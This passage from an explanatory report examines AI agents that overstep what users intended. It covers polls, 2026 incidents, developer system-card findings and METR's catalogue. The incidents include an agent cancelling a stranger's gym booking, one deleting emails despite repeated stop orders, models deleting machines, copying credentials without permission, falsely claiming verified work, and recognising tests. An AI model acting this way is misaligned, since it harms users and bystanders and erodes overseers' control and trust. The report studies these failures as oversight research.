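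Surveys about personal tasks show a similar pattern. According to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, Americans are comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring tasks such as proofreading, but less comfortable with it doing their taxes or handling their finances. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*, based on a January 2026 survey of 2,299 US adults, reports that people are growing more comfortable with AI acting on their behalf but set firm limits where money is involved.

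In a survey by Storable, which sells software to self-storage businesses, 60% of Americans would not let AI handle their money without a person involved, and 49% would not let it handle their health. Only 8% would hand over every task on the list. Storable concludes that trust depends on how reversible the outcome feels. This conclusion fits the students' objections to an agent that sent an email without a preview, but the tasks in the survey also differ in importance and privacy, so the results can't show that reversibility explains the answers.

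These polls measure what people would hand over to AI, not how they would feel if it acted unprompted. Someone might let an agent buy groceries on request but be angry if it placed an order unasked. People who would never let an agent move their money might still welcome an unrequested warning that a payment was about to overdraw their account.

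## Incidents and developers' disclosures

Incident reports, unlike polls and imagined scenarios, can show what happens when an agent with real access does something its user did not want. But they often rely on one person's account. Three cases from 2026 differ in how much the user had left unsaid.

| | Gym waiting list | Email inbox | Grocery order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | A class booking, then a higher place on a waiting list | Suggestions of emails to archive or delete, with no action until approval | Groceries from a photographed list |
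| What the user left unsaid | That other people should keep their places | Nothing important | Whether the agent could add anything |
| What the agent seems to have inferred | That it could do whatever the software allowed | That it should clear out old emails | Unclear |
| What the agent did | Removed a stranger from the list | Deleted hundreds of emails | Put 72 eggs in the cart |
| Who bore the cost | The stranger | The user | The user |

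### A stranger's place on a waiting list

The gym case happened in April 2026 and became public in August. Andrew Bird, who runs an AI company in Melbourne, asked an agent to book him into a popular Pilates class. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness, found a flaw in the gym's booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

Bird was also fourth on a waiting list, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent replied that it had already cancelled the first person's booking as a test, so Bird was now third. He told it to reverse the change, but it could not. The person it had removed would have to rejoin at the back, and nobody seems to have told them.

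People disagree about how far Bird prompted this. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature offered. But the Australian broadcaster ABC, which broke the story, reported that the agent made the first cancellation before Bird asked to move up the waiting list. If so, the agent was not interpreting a vague request. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), instead describes the removal as an unintended way of achieving what Bird had requested.

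The removal was unauthorised on either account. Someone who asks to move up a waiting list normally means by a route the gym permits. Bird also had no right to cancel another member's booking, so his approval would not have made the removal acceptable, and asking him first would have helped only if he had said no.

The earlier calculation of when to ask counted only the user's losses. Here a wrong guess did Bird very little harm, and he told the ABC it was "not the end of the world". An agent that weighs only harm to its user would have little reason to ask before acting in such a case.

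It is also unclear who would be legally responsible. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that the candidates include the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and the operator of the vulnerable system. Much would depend on what the user had authorised, which is hard to establish when the request never mentioned other people.

Most of the details come from Bird and from the agent's messages. Bird has since deleted his blog post about the incident and declined a BBC interview. The BBC's report appears in SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*.

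### A lost instruction

An agent can act against a user's clear instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and told it, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails anyway. It deleted hundreds, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

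Yue said her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses earlier text to fit within the amount a model can process, and that her instruction to wait was lost as a result. The same request had worked on a test inbox, but that inbox was too small to reveal the problem.

Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she later said she might have missed something.

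The loss of the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent didn't follow new ones. A screenshot on programmer Simon Willison's blog shows Yue telling the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm while it continued to run commands. She had to stop it at her computer.

A safer design would have the harness hold every deletion until the user approves it, so that the limit would still apply if the model lost the instruction. Better guesses about what Yue wanted would not have been a reliable remedy, because she had already said what she wanted. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. But users can easily assume that an agent will remember a rule it has already followed.

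### Eggs that were not on the list

In November 2026 Matt Smith, an investor, received 72 eggs after giving an agent a photo of a shopping list. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes the exchange that followed. The agent said it had added four cartons of 18 but had no record of why it chose four. It then suggested it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith pointed out that the list did not include eggs, the agent said it had added them "without any reason".

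An agent could reasonably anticipate that someone needs eggs if, for example, they buy a carton every week and have forgotten to list it. Nothing in this exchange suggests that the agent had noticed such a habit, and 72 eggs is far more than most households need, so the order looks like an error rather than a misjudged attempt to help.

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence either way, since it changed as soon as Smith objected. A coding agent that deleted the database of the software company PocketOS wrote a similar confession, telling the founder that it had "violated every principle I was given". A model writes such explanations afterward, and they may not describe what caused the action.

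Smith also checked out the cart himself, so he had a chance to catch the mistake. A note that the cart contained an item that wasn't on the list would have been easier to notice than four cartons among the rest of the shopping.

### What developers found in their own models

Some developers, who can examine far more sessions than journalists can, have reported that their models take too much initiative. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, it listed "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations (Kimi, 2026). Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long and difficult tasks. When K3 encounters a minor problem or an ambiguous request partway through a task, it may make unexpected decisions for the user.

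The explanation is plausible, since an agent that stops at every small doubt would rarely finish a long task, but Moonshot doesn't say how often the problem occurs. It advises developers who need firm boundaries to write more explicit limits into the model's instructions. Lim and Neo's test partly supports this advice, since a written rule greatly reduced K3's forbidden edits but did not eliminate them. Such a rule also helps only with actions that someone has thought to prohibit.

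Moonshot also warns in its announcement that K3's output may become highly unstable if it takes over a session that another model began. Lim and Neo's comparison between models therefore needs some care, because K3 took over from another model in their test and its high rates may partly reflect the switch.

In July 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a report on GPT-5.6's abilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still at a low rate.

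To measure this before release, OpenAI took its staff's coding sessions and had both models continue them from the same points. Another model simulated the results of their commands. A monitor then read each model's reasoning and graded its last turn for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

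GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use by its staff. OpenAI observed no level 4 actions. It describes these results as evidence about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of what the public would experience, partly because its staff often use the highest reasoning settings.

In one case, a user authorised a model to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, but did not say what to do if their names were missing. When the model could not find the names where it looked, it chose three different machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work. Asking the user would have taken seconds, whereas the deletion was hard to undo.

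In another case, a user asked the model to keep a data-processing job running. To do so, the model searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine, although the user had not authorised this method.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its tendency to treat anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. It suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort is partly responsible, and found that instructions emphasising persistence could make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between low and high effort, but they averaged results across four models, which could hide an effect in one of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of unauthorised actions in their test, so a model can be worse than its predecessor in this respect and still better than its competitors.

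OpenAI's standard tests showed a much smaller change. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided overwriting the user's changes and data | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Avoided overwriting them and completed the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Followed rules on confirming financial transactions | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Followed rules on confirming high-stakes messages | 0.98 | 0.99 |
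| Followed other confirmation rules | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Both models scored high on confirmation, probably because they had a written policy on when to ask. In the cases of the virtual machines and the credentials, the model had to recognise the limit itself. A good score for following confirmation rules is therefore weak evidence that a model will ask in a situation the rules do not cover.

After releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. These users had given the model full access to their computers without the usual protective barrier. OpenAI called the deletions an "honest mistake", saying the model had meant to change a temporary setting. It responded by adding safeguards and steering users towards safer permission settings.

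OpenAI called a later model, GPT-6 Astra, "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to the news site Transformer. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to unsafe requests. This result does not show whether Astra is also better at staying within the scope of harmless requests.

Transformer reports two findings that also make Astra's behaviour harder to assess. Apollo Research, which also tested the model, said the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. The second finding is a large drop in how much a monitor can learn from Astra's written reasoning.

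Whether a model recognises tests may matter less in simulations that start from real sessions, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, very rarely reasoned about grading in that simulation. The drop in readable reasoning could matter more, because OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 relied on the model's reasoning and the same method could miss more problems in Astra.

### A catalogue of agent incidents

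Anthropic has also disclosed overeager actions by Claude, such as the attempt to delete branches on a shared server. Its system cards describe many more cases, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected 21 of them in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026). The catalogue covers incidents in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. It had 44 entries in June 2026, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* gives the same number.

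METR grades each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.7, then places incidents within each tier.

An agent can overreach without being deceptive, or the reverse. The gym agent overreached but told Bird what it had done. In another case from the GPT-5.6 system card, the model wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. This was deceptive but required no extra access or authority.

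METR found elements of both in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is encouraging, but the catalogue can include only incidents that somebody noticed, so it provides little evidence about how many would escape monitoring.

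METR's idea of overreach is broader than this report's because it includes agents that cheat on a test, which may not serve the user's goal at all. It is also narrower because the agent must have acted knowingly. This rules out honest mistakes, so the egg order would probably not qualify.

The sources of the 44 incidents also affect what the catalogue can show:

- 21 came from Anthropic's system cards;
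- 18 came from METR's own tests of models' capabilities;
- 3 came from an OpenAI blog post;
- 2 came from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR included every public case it found described in enough detail, so a developer that publishes more detail will have more entries. Anthropic's large share therefore does not mean that Claude overreaches more than other models. METR's own tests produced more than 100 successful attempts to cheat, from which it chose the 18 it found most interesting. It warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

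News reports are selective in other ways. The gym case became public only because the agent told Bird about the cancellation and Bird wrote about it. If the agent had not mentioned it, Bird might have assumed that someone had dropped out, and the stranger would have had little chance of discovering the cause. Public reports may therefore miss much of the harm that agents do to people other than their users. They also omit the occasions when an agent correctly guessed what someone needed, because people don't file incident reports about successes.

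The cause of even a well-publicised incident may be disputed. ICAEW recounts a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had disrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was misconfigured permissions, which could have led to the same problem with any tool or with a person.

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a failure is possible, and it can show what harm the failure caused. Estimating how often the failure happens would require a count of comparable sessions, including those where nothing went wrong. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. Such investigations could settle disputes about causes, but calculating a rate would also require companies to publish how much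 their agents are used.
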